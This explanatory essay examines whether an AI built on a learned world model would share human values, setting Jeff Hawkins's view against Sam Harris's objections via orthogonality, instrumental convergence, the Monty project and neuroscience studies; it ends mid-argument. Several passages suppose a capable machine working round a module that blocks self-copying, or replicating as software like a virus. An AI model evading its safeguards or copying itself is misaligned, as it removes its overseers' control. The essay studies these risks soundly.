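# Would an AI Built on a Learned World Model Share Human Values? Intelligence, Goals and the Hawkins–Harris Debate

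## World models, goals and the three claims in dispute

In artificial intelligence, a world model is a learned internal representation that predicts what will happen, including the results of actions a system might take. Engineers build such models into robots and game-playing programs, and some researchers think intelligence is the ability to learn one. A very good world model would contain a great deal of information about people, including what they value. People who work on AI safety disagree about whether a machine with such a model would share those values, work against them, or have no goals of its own.

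Jeff Hawkins, a neuroscientist who wrote *A Thousand Brains* (2021), concludes that intelligent machines will not turn against their makers. Sam Harris, a writer and podcast host with a doctorate in neuroscience, concludes that nothing guarantees this. Harris draws on the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who both warn that a very capable machine with badly chosen goals could do enormous harm. Yet Hawkins and Harris both accept that a system's level of intelligence does not determine its goals. Looking at the parts of a goal-seeking system separately helps explain how they reach opposite conclusions from this shared premise.

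### Model, evaluator and planner

Researchers use the term "world model" loosely. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) notes that it is applied to learned simulators, video generators and much else, and defines it broadly as a learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. A program trained only to predict the next frame of a video could qualify. The argument about machine motives requires a narrower kind of model, one that also predicts the results of actions, because choosing between actions requires predicting what each would do.

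Hawkins means this narrower kind. In the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Jeff Hawkins* (2021), he compares a world model to an architect's model of a house, which lets people work out the view from a window or the distance from the garage to the pool without going there. Unlike the architect's model, the brain's model learns. Someone who twists the cap of a water bottle expects it to turn a certain way, and if it turns the other way, the surprise leads the brain to correct its model.

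Let $s$ be the present state of the world, $a$ an action and $s'$ the next state. When the agent does $a$ in state $s$, the world moves to $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$. A world model is an approximation of that probability, $\hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)$. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) uses this definition, with a bound on how much $\hat{P}$ may differ from $P$. The definition doesn't include any measure of how good or bad $s'$ is. The environments in the paper have states, actions and transition probabilities, but no reward.

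The distinction between good and bad comes from the evaluator, the part of a system that scores predicted outcomes as better or worse. We can write it as a function $U(s')$ that takes an outcome and returns a number. Other names for it include the Judge, the cost module and the reward function. In humans and other mammals, Hawkins calls it the "old brain", meaning roughly everything outside the neocortex, the folded outer sheet where he locates the world model.

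As Abel and Ho (2026) explain in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, a score of 7 means nothing on its own. If every score were doubled and then raised by three, the system would make all the same choices, because the scores matter only through the preferences they express.

A planner puts the two together. It searches for the action whose predicted outcomes have the highest expected score:

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s, a)\, U(s')$$

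For each available action, the agent multiplies the score of every outcome possible under its model by that outcome's probability, then adds up the results. It picks the action with the largest total. Over many steps, it compares whole courses of action in the same way. Zhu describes the problem as a search for the policy with the highest expected total reward, where a policy is a rule that maps what the agent has observed and its current task to an action.

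An agent is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. The textbook agent has a model, an evaluator and a planner, but these terms describe functions, and a real system need not have a separate component for each. For example, engineers can train a network to act well without building in an explicit model or planner.

A final goal is an outcome that a system pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is one that it pursues because it helps to reach a final goal. Abel and Ho describe a runner who wants to avoid injury, learns that regular stretching prevents it, and starts to stretch. Learning this fact gave the runner a new instrumental goal without changing what the runner ultimately wanted. Psychologists test for goals by checking whether behaviour changes with new knowledge. If the water in a maze has moved and a rat soon stops running to the old spot, they infer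 that the rat was pursuing the water. A rat that keeps running there seems more likely to be acting out of habit.

Alignment, finally, is the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value.

### The river and the tigers

In *A Thousand Brains*, Hawkins imagines a hungry animal whose neocortex supplies two routes to food, one along a river and the other across an open field where tigers live. Its old brain associates tigers with danger and rules out the route across the field.

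Suppose the animal's model predicts that the river route takes 30 minutes and carries no danger, while the field route takes 10 minutes and carries a 5% chance of a tiger attack. If the evaluator counts an attack as $k$ lost minutes, the expected loss is 30 minutes for the river and $10 + 0.05k$ minutes for the field. The planner picks the route with the lower expected loss, which is also the one with the higher expected score.

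| Route | Attack ignored ($k = 0$) | Attack = 400 minutes | Attack = 1,000 minutes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| River | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Field | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Choice | Field | Tie | River |

An evaluator that counts only walking time sends the animal across the field. One that counts an attack as 1,000 lost minutes sends it along the river, which scores 30 minutes against 60 for the field. The choice flips when an attack counts as 400 lost minutes. The model is the same in every column, with the same routes, times and tigers. Two animals could agree about every fact of their situation and still take different routes, and giving both a better map would not by itself make them choose the same route.

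New facts can also change the choice without any change in the evaluator. If an attack still counts as 1,000 minutes but the animal learns that most of the tigers have left, the field becomes the better route again once the chance of an attack falls below 2%. In general, the field is better whenever the probability of an attack multiplied by its penalty in minutes is less than 20. So an onlooker who sees the animal cross the field cannot tell whether it is reckless or knows that an attack is unlikely.

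Richens and colleagues describe three methods that each use two of an agent's model, goal and behaviour to work out the third. Planning derives behaviour from a model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods, infers the goal from behaviour and a model. Their own method recovers the model from behaviour and a goal. Behaviour alone is not enough to recover the goal or the model, which is one reason it is hard to find out a machine's goals by watching it.

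The example is a fairly easy case for the notation, because minutes and tiger attacks can be put on one scale, while other preferences cannot. Abel and Ho recount a proof that some ways of sorting behaviour into acceptable and unacceptable match no reward function of the simplest kind, in which the reward depends only on the latest state. Someone could therefore know exactly which conduct they would accept from a machine and still be unable to write it as a reward function of that kind.

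### Two definitions of intelligence

Hawkins uses the word "intelligence" only for the model. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he defines it as "the ability to learn a model of the world" and adds that having a more sophisticated model makes one smarter. By this standard, the cautious animal and the reckless one are equally intelligent. An animal with the same capacity to learn but no evaluator would be just as intelligent, although it would presumably do nothing and starve.

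The AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter define the word by results. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, went through ten definitions by psychologists and looked for what they had in common. All of them concerned an individual dealing with an environment. They also involved some idea of success, which implies an objective, and they stressed learning, which implies that the individual does not know everything about the environment in advance. Legg and Hutter boiled this down to "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formal measure has the shape

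$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} w_\mu V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent's policy, $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is how much reward it can expect to earn in environment $\mu$, and $w_\mu$ is the weight that the environment gets in the total.

Legg and Hutter also consider a definition close in spirit to Hawkins's. In 1921 the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon called intelligence the capacity for knowledge, together with the knowledge possessed. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library would then be intelligent. They answer that knowledge, or the capacity for it, is not sufficient, and that a system must be able to use what it knows for some purpose.

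Hawkins can easily answer the library example, because a library does not learn. The two definitions do conflict over a machine that learns superbly but does nothing, which Hawkins would call intelligent. In an earlier paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (2006), Legg and Hutter observe that without any objective an agent's intelligence "would have no observable consequences". Hawkins can accept this, since he describes a map on its own as inert.

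The choice of definition settles part of the dispute. If intelligence is the learning of a model, an intelligent thing with no goals is possible more or less by definition, but if intelligence is success at reaching goals, "an intelligent machine with no goals" sounds close to a contradiction. Neither definition determines what engineers will build, and changing definitions halfway through an argument can mislead. Someone can establish that a model has no goals, call the model "intelligence", and wrongly conclude that intelligent machines in general have no goals. Hawkins grants that a working system needs some kind of body, physical or virtual, some sort of goals, and safeguards, as well as an artificial neocortex. The practical question concerns that whole system, whichever part of it is called intelligent.

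Neither definition specifies which goals an intelligent system has. Legg and Hutter state that individuals' goals may vary, and their measure would give a high score to an agent that was very good at achieving terrible goals.

Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* that researchers also interpret the same evidence differently depending on how they conceive of intelligence. In their account, researchers who think of it as one universal capacity worry most about superintelligence, while those who think of it as many separate capacities see various dangers in different domains. They put Legg and Hutter in the first group. Hawkins probably belongs near that group, since he believes that a single learning algorithm runs throughout the neocortex, so his disagreement with Harris cannot simply be an example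 of this split.

There is also a mathematical link between the two definitions, and it runs in one direction. Richens and colleagues consider an agent that can pursue any goal made of up to $n$ successive steps, and that succeeds at least $1 - \delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. They prove that the agent's policy determines a world model whose error is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

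for a transition whose true probability is $P$. The proof works by offering the agent either-or goals. Which alternative the agent goes for shows which one it is better placed to achieve, and enough of these choices pin down the probabilities. Take the tigers again, with $P = 0.05$. An agent that managed goals of 101 steps at 90% of the best possible success rate would carry in its behaviour an estimate of the risk accurate to within about 3 percentage points. At 1,001 steps the figure is about 1 point.

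The guarantee does not cover agents that aim only at the very next step, for which Richens and colleagues show that no such model can be recovered, and it assumes that the agent observes its environment fully. A follow-up paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), removes the assumption of full observation and requires a less general agent. An agent that is competent in Legg and Hutter's sense, at least at long tasks, therefore has a model in Hawkins's sense. The proof does not show the converse, that an agent with a model must pursue a goal.

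### Three claims

With the terms in place, the dispute comes down to three claims:

1. A world model has no goals of its own.
2. A system that understands human values will come to hold them.
3. A capable system with almost any goal will acquire dangerous instrumental goals.

Hawkins's case rests on the claim about world models. Few people would defend the claim about understanding in such a bare form, but something like it lies behind the hope that a sufficiently intelligent machine would be too wise to do anything monstrous. That claim is hard to reconcile with the view that world models have no goals, because a good world model describes human values, among other things, and describing a value would not seem to make it a goal.

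The claim about instrumental goals is a stronger version of the instrumental convergence thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that sufficiently intelligent agents with any of a wide range of final goals will pursue similar intermediate ones. The claim adds that these intermediate goals are dangerous. The hungry animal illustrates how such goals arise. Suppose the evaluator scores only eating, with no penalty for an attack, and the model predicts that a mauled animal never reaches the food. If the river route is safe, the planner will avoid the tigers, although nobody gave it a goal of staying alive. The claim could be true of agents in general even if world models have no goals, since it concerns systems that already have an evaluator and a planner.

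Bostrom's paper also defends the orthogonality thesis, which holds, with some caveats, that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Hawkins says something similar when he tells Fridman that a machine will have no desire to live unless somebody puts one there. Some people use the idea that intelligence does not imply particular goals to reassure us that a brilliant machine need not want to dominate, because that desire comes from evolution and not from intelligence. Others use it to warn that such a machine need not want to be good, because kindness does not come from intelligence either.

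Both inferences are sound, but neither is enough to settle whether AI is safe. The reassuring one also requires that harmful goals will not get into a machine by mistake or arise as means to harmless ones. The warning also requires that people will build machines that pursue goals and are powerful enough for a badly chosen goal to matter.

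## Hawkins's argument that a world model wants nothing

Hawkins bases his view of machine motives on a theory of the neocortex, which in humans is a sheet two or three millimetres thick and about the size of a large dinner napkin. Its regions do different jobs, such as seeing, hearing and understanding language, but their circuitry looks much the same. The neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that they all run the same basic algorithm, and that the human neocortex grew large by repeating a single unit many times. Studies of blind people offer some support for this, because regions that would normally handle vision often process touch or hearing instead.

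### Columns, movement and votes

The repeated unit is the cortical column. In *Jeff Hawkins and Viviane Clay on the Thousand Brains Theory*, a 2025 interview on The Jim Rutt Show podcast, Hawkins says a human brain has about 150,000 columns, each the size of a small grain of rice and containing 50,000 to 100,000 neurons. A column receives input from only one small patch of skin or retina, but it can learn the shape of a whole object if the patch moves and the column keeps track of the patch's location.

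Keeping track of location requires a coordinate system, or reference frame. Suppose a column's model of a coffee mug is a table $M$ that lists the feature at each location on the mug. When a fingertip at location $x$ moves by $d$, the column predicts that the fingertip will feel

$$M(x + d)$$

Neuroscientists had already found cells outside the neocortex, called grid cells and place cells, that track an animal's location in a room. Hawkins guessed that columns contain similar cells, and says researchers have since found them wherever in the cortex they have looked.

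Columns also pool their guesses, which Hawkins calls voting. One finger might touch a rim, which could belong to a mug, a bowl or a glass, while another touches a handle, which could belong to a mug, a jug or a suitcase. Only the mug fits both. A single finger would have to move around the object to reach the same answer. Voting would also explain how people can recognise a picture that flashes up too briefly for their eyes to move.

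Hawkins extends this to abstract knowledge. Historical events have locations on a timeline, and a mathematical operation can be a movement from one place to another in a space of concepts. He admits that he has only parts of the answer. He is confident because the brain regions that handle abstract thought look almost identical to the ones that handle touch and vision, so they probably work the same way. That inference seems reasonable, although not all neuroscientists accept that one algorithm runs throughout the neocortex.

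The movement $d$ is the important detail for the dispute over motives. The table gives the result of each movement but not which movement to make, so something has to choose. Hawkins says that every column, as far as anyone knows, has a motor output. The neocortex therefore helps to move the eyes and fingers as well as modelling what they find, and this makes it less like a printed map, his favourite comparison, than he suggests.

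### From the neocortex to machines

Hawkins, in *A Thousand Brains*, applies the theory to AI in chapters 10 and 11, "The Future of Machine Intelligence" and "The Existential Risks of Machine Intelligence". The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence is the ability to learn a model of the world, which in people is the work of the neocortex.
2. Hunger, fear, aggression and other drives come from older parts of the brain.
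3. Engineers can copy the neocortex's way of learning and leave the older parts out.
4. A model does not develop drives of its own, however good it becomes.
5. Therefore an intelligent machine will have motives only if its designers put them in.

Hawkins aims this argument at people who expect a machine to start wanting things once it is intelligent enough. If he is right, their mistake is understandable. Humans are the most intelligent creatures we know, and they also have an old brain, so high intelligence has always come with animal drives. He told Fridman that people look at the damage humans have done to other species and assume that intelligent machines would behave the same way. On the Jim Rutt podcast, he accused Bostrom of going badly wrong here too. That criticism fails because Bostrom also denies that intelligence brings particular goals with it.

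The conclusion is ambiguous. It could mean that a machine will have no motives unless somebody gives it some, which the premises support. But it could also mean that every motive a machine ends up with will be one somebody intended. Hawkins needs this stronger claim to reassure people about machines that do useful work, because people will have given those machines goals.

Hawkins hopes that robots will one day build a habitat for people on Mars, and he remarks in the book that nobody would want to send construction workers there only to find them lying in the sun all day. So the robots need goals. He described to Rutt how one of them might find that it has a broken tool and no screwdriver, look for something with the right properties, and try a nail clipper. The robot would derive the goal of finding a nail clipper from its model and the job it already had, without anyone giving it that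 goal. This ability would make it useful so far from Earth, but it also means that designers who put in one motive will get others that they did not list. Finding a nail clipper is harmless, but the five steps do not show whether the unlisted goals would stay harmless in a much more capable machine.

### The map and the register

Hawkins uses the map analogy to support the premise that models do not develop drives. A map of a region can help a family find the coast or help raiders find a town to burn, and no amount of extra detail will give the map goals. He repeated the comparison to Rutt and concluded that building a modelling system like the neocortex is about as risky in itself as drawing a map.

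An animal builds its model of the world while it acts, whereas a printed map is finished before anyone uses it. *Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that describing the world and evaluating it, which standard accounts of purposeful behaviour keep separate, emerge together from an agent's goals. The agent's picture of the world would then depend partly on what it is trying to do. Similarly, a sailor's chart and a hiker's map of the same coast differ because sailors and hikers use them for different purposes.

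If that is right, a learned model may never be neutral in the way Hawkins's analogy suggests. It still would not follow that the model wants anything, just as a chart drawn around a sailor's concerns has no desires of its own. A more modest, practical worry is that a model learned in pursuit of one goal might leave out things that matter when someone gives it another.

In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, Hawkins also compares intelligent machines to computers. He says that a computer, once built, is not going to change the way it computes, and that it cannot add a register (a small store inside the processor) to itself. Nobody can predict everything that people will do with the computer, and some of them will write viruses. But he distinguishes such surprises from things that cannot happen unless somebody goes out of their way to make them happen. He would put a machine acquiring its own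 desire to live in the second group.

The analogy works for hardware, since a copy of the neocortex will not grow a hypothalamus. However, programmers routinely use software to imitate a processor with more registers than the computer's own, so what a machine can do depends on its software as well as its parts. If a motive can be a pattern in what a system has learned, the system could acquire one without a new part. Hawkins could reply that somebody still has to write the program that imitates the extra registers. That works for ordinary software, but nobody writes out what a learning system learns. To extend the reply to learning systems, he would have to show that training never produces unintended motives, which his critics more or less deny.

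### Brakes and self-replication

Besides a body and goals, Hawkins wants a working machine to have built-in safeguards, like the automatic braking in his car. The car normally follows his commands, but it brakes on its own if it detects an obstacle he is about to hit. He writes that one could describe this as obedience to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, or just as a safety feature that engineers built in. When Fridman suggested that an AI system might usefully refuse some requests, Hawkins brought up the car again. He accepts machines designed to ignore some commands, but denies that a machine will ignore commands because it has come up with purposes of its own.

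Steven Byrnes, a researcher on the safety of brain-like AI, accepts much of Hawkins's framework but doubts that the comparison with brakes carries over, because a braking system never has to deal with a car that is trying to crash. Suppose engineers add a module that detects and blocks any attempt to copy the machine's source code. If the machine's goals give it a reason to copy itself, it will look for a way round the module, and it understands far more about the world than the module does. Byrnes would install such modules anyway, especially for the early period when a machine is still clumsy and might do damage by accident. But he doesn't expect them to restrain a highly intelligent machine unless its goals also favour keeping them in place.

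The objection matters only if a machine has a motive to get round its safeguards. Hawkins thinks it will not have one, so in his view the safeguards need only catch errors. If he is wrong about motives, they would provide only weak protection.

Hawkins told Fridman that he thinks AI is dangerous, and he expects people to apply it badly, sometimes with results nobody foresaw. He disagrees with others only about whether AI systems would by themselves create an existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. He says that humans are very good at surviving and that it would be very difficult to kill them all.

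Hawkins considers self-replication the most serious danger. Something that copies itself can spread out of control whether or not it is intelligent, and he thinks an engineered virus is more likely to kill people than a robot is. He adds that evolution requires replication, presumably meaning that natural selection gave animals their will to survive but cannot give one to machines that don't copy themselves. His rule is never to create a self-replicating system. He sees no conflict between this rule and building very intelligent systems, which he expects to help people understand such risks better.

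Hawkins also expects nobody to build a self-replicating machine in the next hundred years. A factory that builds factories would have to mine its materials, find its energy and run the entire supply chain, and he says it isn't really self-replication if people take part.

But this estimate applies to physical machines. An AI system that runs as software could replicate as a computer virus does, by copying its files to another computer, which takes access and some computing power but no mines or factories. It is also hard to keep replication and intelligence as separate as Hawkins wants, because a capable system that had a use for copies of itself could work out how to make them without anyone designing it to replicate. His rule against self-replication is sensible, but keeping it would require engineers to do more than avoid building self-replicating factories.

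### Where the drives come from

Hawkins's premise is that drives come from older parts of the brain, and many neuroscientists would object to it as he states it. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside*, Cesario, Johnson and Eisthen (2020) dispute a picture common in psychology, in which evolution added new structures for reasoning on top of old ones for instinct and emotion. They point out that all vertebrates share the same basic brain regions, which evolution modified in different lineages without adding a separate rational layer.

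Hawkins writes that a crocodile's brain is roughly equivalent to a human's but lacks a proper neocortex. However, crocodiles and birds have a pallium, a region closely related to the mammalian neocortex. The researcher Tegan McCaslin compared the bird pallium with the primate neocortex and found no obvious difference in intelligence for a given number of neurons. The neurons are arranged differently in space, but some evidence suggests that they connect to each other in similar ways. The cerebellum and the thalamus, which Hawkins would assign to the old brain, also expanded massively in human evolution, along with the neocortex.

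The neocortex also contains part of the brain's machinery for pursuing goals. Rusu and Pennartz (2020) review how the prefrontal cortex, which is part of the neocortex, works with the hippocampus, the striatum and dopamine-producing cells in the midbrain to fit habits into longer sequences of planned behaviour. They link the orbital and medial areas of the prefrontal cortex to goal-directed behaviour in particular.

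This is a problem for the premise that engineers can copy the neocortex's way of learning and leave out the rest of the brain, though it doesn't show that a neocortex on its own would want anything. If planning depends on all these structures working together, a machine that copied only one of them might not be very intelligent.

Byrnes thinks Hawkins is right in spirit but draws the boundary differently. He divides the brain into a part that learns from scratch and a part that steers it. The learning part is useless to an animal at birth, much like an artificial neural network with random settings, and becomes more useful with experience. It includes the neocortex or pallium, the hippocampus, the amygdala, part of the basal ganglia, and parts of the thalamus and cerebellum. The steering part includes the hypothalamus and the brainstem. It pushes the animal towards plans that involve winning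 allies, for example, and away from plans that involve falling off cliffs. On his account, the learning part isn't new, because even the earliest vertebrates had simple versions of it.

This version avoids most of the anatomical objections because it makes no claim about which structures are older. It is also better supported than the original. A system that learns everything from scratch starts with nothing that would make friendship good and a lion attack bad, rather than the reverse. It can learn more about what lions do, but the preference has to come from somewhere else. So Hawkins's central claim holds in a modified form: a learning part with no steering would have no preference between outcomes.

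The new boundary matters to engineers, however. Hawkins told Rutt that his team is not emulating the amygdala, which he associates with aggression and the choice between fighting and fleeing. Byrnes puts the amygdala in the learning part of the brain. He also thinks that both halves of a thought such as "I want to get out of debt" are learned, with the meaning held in the neocortex and the wanting in the striatum. If so, many of an adult's wants are in the part that learns, even though the signals that shaped them came from the part that steers. Whether a machine had motives would then depend on whether anything steered its learning, and leaving out the structures that people associate with emotion would be neither necessary nor sufficient to prevent them.

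Neither version explains how people come to want to be popular, a gap Byrnes acknowledges. On Hawkins's account, the neocortex can represent whether someone is popular but attaches no value to it, while the old brain attaches value to things but is too simple to represent popularity. Perhaps innate circuits respond to simple cues such as a smile or a glare, and the learning part gradually ties its richer concepts to them. Byrnes found no answer in Hawkins's book and regards the problem as unsolved. It matters for machines because people would presumably want an artificial steering system to favour things like honesty or human welfare, which are at least as hard to represent as popularity.

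### Monty and its goals

Hawkins and his colleagues have been turning the theory into software called Monty, after Mountcastle. They began at Numenta, a company Hawkins founded in 2005, and released the code in November 2024 under a licence that lets anyone use it for any purpose. The work continues at a non-profit, the Thousand Brains Project. Its talk *The Legend of Monty* (2025) covers the project's history, including a robot hackathon and work with ultrasound.

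Monty's counterpart to a column is a learning module. Viviane Clay, who directs the project, told Rutt that the team usually shows Monty each object once by touch, or from 14 angles by camera, and that Monty can then recognise the object from new viewpoints and despite noise. *Thousand-Brains Systems* (2025) reports that this way of learning is rapid and continual and needs little computation. In 2025 Monty did little beyond sensing, so it could move a sensor over a mug but couldn't wash the mug.

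Monty's design is directly relevant to the map analogy. The Thousand Brains Project states that sensory and motor processing are "not broken up and handled by distinct architectures" in Monty, and that every level involves both. *Modelling goal-defined behavior through model-based policy recursion*, a reply by the team on the project's forum, explains that every learning module contains a component that generates goals from the objects the module has modelled. The team expects the same throughout the neocortex, with no single region in charge of planning. In 2026 the developers renamed these outputs from "goal states" to "goals". The project's note on the change, *State -> Message, GoalState -> Goal*, defines a goal as a message from a learning module or a sensor module to the motor system.

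So Monty's models do produce goals, although so far these mostly help it to sense and recognise things. If a module cannot yet tell a mug from a bowl, a useful goal would be to have the sensor where a mug's handle would be. In the Thousand Brains Project's documentation, *Decompose Goals into Subgoals & Communicate* gives a more ambitious example. A module that models dinner tables would receive the goal of having the table set. If it found the fork in the wrong place, it would pass a subgoal to a module that models forks, which could pass another to a module that controls a hand. None of these modules contains enough knowledge to set the table alone. The team has not built this yet, and the project's *Interpret Goal States in Motor System & Switch Policies* lists an even simpler mechanism as future work, in which a goal would switch the motor system from a slow, thorough search to a quick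 sweep.

The guide leaves open where the dinner-table module would get its goal. In *The Thousand Brains Project* (2024), their paper on the design, Clay and her colleagues suggest that the top goal might be an innate requirement. They also intend later versions to use reinforcement learning, which would mean giving Monty some kind of reward. Both ideas fit Hawkins's view that final goals come from outside the model. But the modules would work out all the goals below the top one for themselves, and those would determine what the machine did from moment to moment. Monty's models therefore supply instrumental goals and need something else to supply a final one, so "a model has no goals" is too simple a description of Monty.

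The team's public discussion of risk is mostly about what people might do with the technology. In the Thousand Brains Project's *On the risks and benefits of open-sourcing*, a forum post from around the start of 2026, Clay argues that nobody can keep a powerful technology away from malicious users for long, so it is safer to let everyone study it and develop defences. She adds that Monty's workings are easy to inspect, which makes it easier to add safeguards, and that the project's patents will help to stop a few companies from taking control of it. A forum member replied that the rich would still own the factories and supply chains even if the code were open. Clay conceded that many applications will need robots that not everyone can afford, and said that Monty was nowhere near replacing anyone's job. She does not list a machine pursuing unwanted goals of its own among the dangers, as one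 would expect if the team shares Hawkins's view.

Hawkins has not changed his position much since the book. Thousand Brains Project's *2026 and Beyond* (2025), the published outline of his December 2025 talk, covers the project's mission, principles and plans to expand the community, build a platform and add capabilities, but has no item on risk. Earlier that year he told Rutt that the machines would not run out of control or take over the world. He also said that somebody has to assign them tasks and goals, separately from the modelling system, and that people must be careful about that part. Monty's licence allows anyone who downloads the code to assign those goals.

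## Harris's objections and Hawkins's replies

Hawkins put his case to Harris on July 9, 2021, in *The Future of Intelligence*, episode 255 of Harris's podcast Making Sense. The conversation starts with cortical columns and reference frames, then moves to AI risk, the alignment problem and the distinction between reason and emotion. Only subscribers can hear all of it. Fridman asked Hawkins about the disagreement soon afterwards, and that interview includes part of Hawkins's answer to Harris.

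### Reason without emotion

Harris objected that reason and emotion cannot be cleanly separated. If good reasoning depends on feeling, engineers who copy the neocortex but leave out the old brain may build a machine that reasons badly. Whatever they add to fix it may also give it motives.

Much of the evidence comes from the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who studied people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes. One patient, EVR, lost part of this region when surgeons removed a tumour. His IQ remained very high, but he went bankrupt, his marriage ended, and he could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Saver and Damasio (1991), in *Preserved Access and Processing of Social Knowledge*, tested his social reasoning. He could think of ways to handle an awkward situation and predict their consequences about as well as healthy people could,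 but he didn't choose well in real situations.

Damasio's explanation is that people learn to associate options with bodily feelings, which he called somatic markers, and that these steer them away from bad choices before they have finished thinking. *Insensitivity to Future Consequences Following Damage to Human Prefrontal Cortex* (Bechara, Damasio and colleagues, 1994) introduced a test of this idea, now called the Iowa gambling task. A player starts with $2,000 of play money and turns over 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks. Every card wins some money, and some cards also carry a loss.

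| Decks | Win per card | Losses per 10 cards | Net result per 10 cards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A and B | $100 | $1,250 | $250 lost |
| C and D | $50 | $250 | $250 gained |

Healthy players tended to move to the modest decks, C and D, as the game went on. The patients kept going back to A and B.

In a follow-up, *Deciding Advantageously Before Knowing the Advantageous Strategy* (1997), Bechara, Damasio and colleagues measured sweating in ten healthy players and six patients, and periodically stopped the game to ask what the players understood. Before they could explain what was wrong with the bad decks, the healthy players had begun to avoid them and to sweat when they were about to reach for one. The patients never sweated in anticipation. Three of the six worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them.

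Later researchers questioned both parts of this account. Maia and McClelland (2004), in *A Reexamination of the Evidence for the Somatic Marker Hypothesis*, asked healthy players more detailed questions and found that those who chose well could nearly always say which decks were better. Unconscious feelings may therefore have contributed less to their success than Damasio thought. Fellows and Farah (2005), in *Different Underlying Impairments in Decision-making*, noticed that the bad decks open with a run of wins, so players learn to prefer them and then have to change their minds. When they reordered the cards so that losses came early, patients with ventromedial damage played about as well as healthy people. The patients may have had trouble reversing a learned preference rather than with foresight in general.

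Even on Damasio's own reading, the evidence partly supports Hawkins. The three patients who knew which decks were bad had a decent model of the game but still chose badly, which is roughly what one would expect if modelling and evaluation are separate functions. EVR's test results fit this too. But the damage was to the neocortex, which adds to the evidence that leaving out the old brain might not separate modelling from evaluation.

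The patients' results also suggest that a system needs some kind of evaluator to decide well, however much it knows. Hawkins already accepts that a working machine needs goals. Feelings do the evaluating in people, but a chess program scores positions without anything like emotion. So the gambling task gives no reason to think that a machine needs human feelings.

Hawkins's claim that reason and emotion can be kept apart is about machines, not people. He told Fridman that he is disappointed in humanity partly because people find it so hard to separate their rational side from their evolutionary heritage. Datadoodle's *Nothing to worry about in AGI*, a listener's blog post about the episode, quotes him telling Harris that people who fear an existential threat "don't understand what intelligence is". His complaint, as in the Fridman interview, is that they expect a machine to behave as humans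 have. This is a fair reply to anyone who expects a machine to be cruel because people are, but Harris was asking whether the part Hawkins wants to copy would work on its own.

### Understanding and believing

Drawing on his own research, Harris argued that understanding a statement already includes provisionally believing it, so even comprehension isn't the neutral process that a map suggests. The idea goes back to the philosopher Spinoza, who thought that people accept a statement as they understand it and can reject it only afterwards, with some effort.

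Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this in *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*. They taught people the supposed meanings of unfamiliar words, such as "a monishna is a star", and told them after each statement whether it was true or false. Sometimes they interrupted participants at that moment with another task. These participants were more likely to remember false statements as true, but no more likely to remember true statements as false. If people held a new statement in mind neutrally until they had judged it, the interruption should have caused both mistakes.

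Harris, Sheth and Cohen (2008) put 14 adults in a brain scanner and showed them statements on subjects ranging from arithmetic to religion. *Functional Neuroimaging of Belief, Disbelief, and Uncertainty* reports that participants judged statements true faster than they judged them false or undecidable, as Spinoza's account predicts. Statements they believed produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the region damaged in Damasio's patients, while statements they rejected produced more in the anterior insula, which also responds to disgusting tastes. Harris and his colleagues suggested that people accept or reject even dry factual claims partly by feeling.

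The response times may also be longer because people need to find something that contradicts a statement before calling it false, which would take extra time whether or not they had believed it first. The scans are similarly ambiguous. The insula takes part in many tasks, so activity there does not establish that anyone felt disgust at incorrect arithmetic.

Harris and Hawkins also discussed the illusory truth effect, in which repetition makes a claim seem truer. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the Conference of Referential Validity*, had students rate plausible statements on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of new statements showed no such rise. Knowledge gives only partial protection, since Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015), in *Knowledge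 Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth*, found the effect even for false statements that contradicted what participants knew.

The studies show that things other than evidence, such as familiarity and possibly feeling, influence what gets into a human model. This counts against the picture of the neocortex as a neutral recorder. It does not show that a model has goals, since a student who starts to believe a false claim after seeing it three times does not come to want anything as a result. The studies leave open whether a model could have preferences about the world.

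A learner keeps whatever predicts well and drops the rest. This is a standard for the model's accuracy, although one could argue that it gives learning itself a goal. If engineers correct a weather model after every wrong forecast, it gets better at predicting storms without developing a preference for any kind of weather. The standard would start to act like a goal if the system could also choose actions to make its predictions come true, but the system would then have a planner as well as a model.

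Hawkins attributes false beliefs mainly to the difficulty of checking them, and little to emotion. He told Fridman that people's models are good for things they can touch and test, such as a water bottle, but that most of what people know comes from others and is hard to check. He would like every child to learn how the brain builds its model and how the model can go wrong. A machine that learned mainly from human writing would presumably have the same trouble with claims it couldn't test, whatever its goals were.

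### Counting the ways to fail

Harris also argued that there are many more ways to build a mind misaligned with us than an aligned one. If only a few of the possible goals are safe, a small mistake in specifying or training a machine's goals will probably produce an unsafe one, even if no one is malicious.

Let $G$ be the set of goals that a machine might end up with, $A$ the goals in that set that people could live with, and $p(g)$ the probability that the way engineers build the machine gives it goal $g$. Then

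$$P(\text{acceptable}) = \sum_{g \in A} p(g)$$

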